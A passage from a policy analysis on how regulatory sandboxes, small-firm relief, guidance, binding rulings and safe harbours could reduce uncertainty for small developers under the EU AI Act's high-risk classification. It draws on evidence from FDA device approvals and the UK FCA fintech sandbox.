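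The EU may set up its own sandbox, but few small developers could use it. According to Lewis Silkin, it would cover only systems under Article 75(1) of the Act. Orrick describes these as systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms or search engines. A startup that builds its CV tool on another company's language model would not qualify.

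Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot sandbox in April 2025. In December its AI agency published 16 guides that drew on the pilot. Most of them explain how to meet the high-risk duties, such as risk management and record-keeping. They should help a startup that knows its tool is high-risk, but they contain much less on how to decide whether it is. The pilot has so far produced documents but no measurements of what participants gained.

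Few firms can take part in a sandbox of that size. If Germany admitted 12 systems a year, it would need almost 12 years to take one from each of the 142 startups that the appliedAI Institute for Europe classified as high-risk. Everyone else would have to learn from what the participants and the authority publish. Norway's data protection authority, which has run an AI sandbox for several years, publishes its reports for this reason. One report covers Secure Practice, a small company that wanted to profile its clients' employees to give them suitable security training. It discusses how to keep employers from seeing individual profiles.

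### Relief for small firms

The mid-2026 amendments extended to "small mid-caps" several kinds of relief that small and medium-sized firms already had. Orrick defines small mid-caps as larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The table shows what each kind of relief does for a developer unsure whether its system is high risk.

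| Relief | Effect on cost | Effect on ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Less to write | A standard form shows what to include, but only once a firm knows it is high-risk |
| Proportionate quality management | Fewer procedures | May add doubt about how little is enough |
| Priority access to sandboxes | Free or cheap advice | Reduces doubt for the firms that get in |
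| Lower caps on fines | Smaller loss after a wrong guess | None |

Only sandbox priority helps with classification, and the amendments may have made it slightly less valuable to the startup, because small firms already had priority and now share it with companies of up to 749 people. The European Commission estimated that extending the relief would help another 8,250 companies. Lewis Silkin sees the extension as filling a gap, since growing companies used to lose their support as soon as they passed the size limit. That is a fair reason, but a five-person firm won't benefit from it for years.

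Proportionate quality management could save the startup the most money, because a quality system accounts for much of the estimated cost of compliance. In its proposed regulation of November 2025, the Commission promised guidelines on which parts small firms may simplify. Until those appear, the founders know they may do less than a large company but not how much less. The new definition of "safety component", which was the change that dealt most directly with ambiguity, applies to firms of every size.

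### Approval times for medical devices

The best evidence that clearer rules make a difference comes from a US study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), in which the economist Ariel Stern examined how long the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve high-risk medical devices. In an early version of the study (2014), Stern used approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in each new category with the first one to follow it.

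The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than followers, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. Stern estimated that this delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. In earlier research on drugs, by contrast, early entrants had an advantage.

Stern found that the novelty of a device's technology made little difference to the delay. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998 some modified versions received a new product code, and these took longer to approve even though the FDA had known the technology for 15 years. The delay seems to have arisen because firms did not know what evidence to submit and officials did not know how to judge it.

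Stern then looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA had published formal guidance. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. FDAnews reports falls ranging from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents.

Small firms were seldom the first to enter new device markets. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. FDAnews reports that small companies made up 6.9% to 17.2% of pioneers in devices, compared with 36.4% to 54.5% in drugs. This fits the idea that small firms can't afford to be the first to find out what the regulator wants, though they may also avoid new device markets because the research is expensive.

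Some of the fall in approval times might have happened without the guidance. The FDA chooses when to publish guidance, and it may wait until it has seen enough applications to know what it wants. By then its staff would be faster anyway. The study also measured how long officials took, so it shows only indirectly how firms behaved.

The result is also hard to apply to the hiring startup because Stern's firms knew that their devices needed approval and were unsure how to get it. They were more like a developer who accepts that its system is high risk but has no technical standard to follow. The study is therefore better evidence for finishing the AI Act's standards than for publishing more classification examples.

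Lower compliance costs can also change behaviour. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examines cases in which the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of established device but not others. More and better new technology followed in the types with relaxed rules, with the largest increases among smaller firms and those with less regulatory experience. Measures that only make compliance cheaper may therefore help small developers even if the rules remain ambiguous.

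### Funding after the UK's financial sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran the first regulatory sandbox, and economists have studied it more closely than any other. Between November 2016 and April 2019, the sandbox admitted 118 firms in five groups. Each firm had a case officer who helped it plan its test, complete its paperwork and understand the rules.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, after entering a sandbox, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found higher survival rates and more patents.

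The FCA chose these firms because they had a genuine innovation, a benefit for consumers and a need for its support, so they might have attracted investors anyway. To account for this, Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had already entered with firms that the FCA would admit later, since both had passed the same selection. They also matched participants with firms outside the sandbox that had the same age, industry, location and gender of chief executive. Both methods gave an increase of about 15%. Neither can rule out that firms applied when they were about to look for money.

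The increase may reflect investors treating entry as a sign of approval, rather than clearer rules. Funding rose most in the first six months, and a year after entry the effect was small and no longer statistically significant, which seems inconsistent with firms gradually learning the law. However, firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officers' advice helped firms without that expertise. A five-person startup without a lawyer would be one of those firms.

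Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found that participants did better than similar outsiders, but participants did no better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the FCA picked companies that were already stronger and that the sandbox did not improve them. The study compared only 46 pairs of companies on their accounts and 38 on fundraising, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

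Hellmann and colleagues did find benefits for other firms. After a company joined the sandbox, more startups entered its industry and raised more money. This may be because competitors can copy a solution the regulator has accepted. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

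An AI sandbox could help outsiders in this way by publishing how it classified borderline products. Its participants may gain less than the British firms did. A financial firm needs the regulator's permission to operate, and a financial sandbox helps it get that permission. The hiring startup needs no permission, so an investor may care less about its exit report.

### The drawbacks of more guidance

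A small firm has to find time to read official guidance. In the proposal mentioned above, the European Commission planned 12 sets of guidelines, on subjects from serious incidents to the supply chain, including one that would cover several other laws. A large vendor can give each document to a specialist, but a startup's founders would have to read them all themselves. The Commission has tried to help with *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page of summaries and examples from its draft. This is probably the right approach, since the employees who tested a classification tool used examples more than legal text.

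Guidance can also become compulsory in practice. The US law firm Wilson Sonsini complained that the average length of applications for devices similar to ones already on sale had grown by more than 150% since 2009, to about 1,185 pages. FDA reviewers worked from a template that often incorporated new guidance, so they were more likely to object when a company overlooked a "suggestion". The firm advises companies that deal with the FDA, and applications may have grown for other reasons. Still, a small AI developer could face the same problem if inspectors treat the Commission's examples as a checklist.

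Outdated official answers stay in circulation. In one edition of the European Commission's FAQ, the classification guidelines are due in February 2026 and the high-risk rules for hiring tools start in August 2026. Both dates were right when officials wrote them but are now wrong. A founder with a saved copy, or a chatbot trained on one, could easily repeat them. The Commission could date every answer and remove outdated ones with little effort.

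An official document can even make firms more hesitant if it shows a regulator's interest but leaves the requirements unsettled. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* examined the period around the FDA's 2007 report on its approach to nanomedicine, which uses tiny particles to treat disease. The study concluded that regulatory uncertainty slowed the move from research to practical applications, particularly on emerging topics, and linked this to reduced business activity.

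Postponing the law gives officials time to finish the guidance, but it also delays the first inspections and court cases, which would settle questions that guidance cannot. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* notes that firms often wait when the rules are unpredictable and an investment is hard to reverse. The hiring startup may put off improving its search function until it knows how authorities will treat the change. If the law had taken effect on time without standards or authorities in place, the startup would still have been guessing, and it would have faced penalties. A delay is easier to defend if the missing guidance and standards arrive well before the new date.

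### Binding rulings and safe harbours

Authorities could give developers firmer answers by issuing binding rulings like those in EU customs law. An importer who does not know which tariff category a product belongs to can ask a national customs authority for a ruling, which normally takes up to 120 days. The ruling holds for three years and binds customs authorities throughout the EU. A similar ruling on the hiring tool would bind both the French and German authorities for as long as the tool matched the description in the ruling.

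Existing procedures for technology are weaker. In the United States, a company can pay the FDA to explain how it would regulate a device. The fee is $5,961, or $2,980 for small businesses, according to AdvaMed (2023), the device industry's association. The FDA's reply points to relevant guidance but is not a formal classification. The FDA also will not say what studies the device needs or agree that it is equivalent to one already on sale. South Korea's confirmation procedure comes closer to a ruling, although startups hesitate to submit the material it requires.

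In the earlier calculation, founders who saw a 50% chance that their tool was high-risk, and a 60% chance that an authority would catch it if so, valued certainty at €60,000. They would gladly pay a fee of a few thousand euros for a ruling. If they instead put the chance of being caught at 20%, claiming the exemption would have an expected cost of €56,000. Asking for a ruling would have an expected cost of €108,000, because they would face a 50% chance of having to comply at €216,000. Unless they could redesign the tool cheaply, they would do better to claim the exemption without asking. Binding rulings will therefore attract the firms most likely to be wrong only if inspections are credible.

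Rulings also need staff, and answering requests could leave an authority with three officials no time for inspections. If one country's ruling counted everywhere, firms might take their questions to the most lenient country. Software updates can also change a product after it has been classified, which seldom happens with imported goods. A ruling could list the changes that would end it, such as adding a score or showing the marks from highest to lowest.

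A *safe harbour* would protect every firm that met certain conditions, without a separate decision for each firm. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) argues that guidance should work as a safe harbour, protecting firms that follow it while letting a firm with a better idea use that instead. It also recommends that regulators discuss doubtful products with firms before launch. For classification, a provider might qualify by describing its product truthfully, comparing it with the Commission's examples and registering its claim.

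Sparing such a firm from fines would change little, since Article 80 already spares providers that make an honest mistake and correct it in time. A more useful safe harbour would give the founders a fixed period, perhaps a year, to comply while the tool stayed on sale. Job applicants would be worse off, because a tool that an authority had found to be high-risk would keep influencing who got interviews before it had the required safeguards. The authority could reduce the harm by letting the startup sell the tool during that period only with the requirement marks switched off.

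Either proposal would help more developers if authorities published their reasoning. The EU keeps its customs rulings in a public database, where importers can look up how officials classified similar products. In 2026, lawmakers removed a possible equivalent for AI developers, the summary of reasons in the register of exempt systems. If an authority ruled on requirement marks and published an anonymous summary, it would answer the question for every other startup that sells them.
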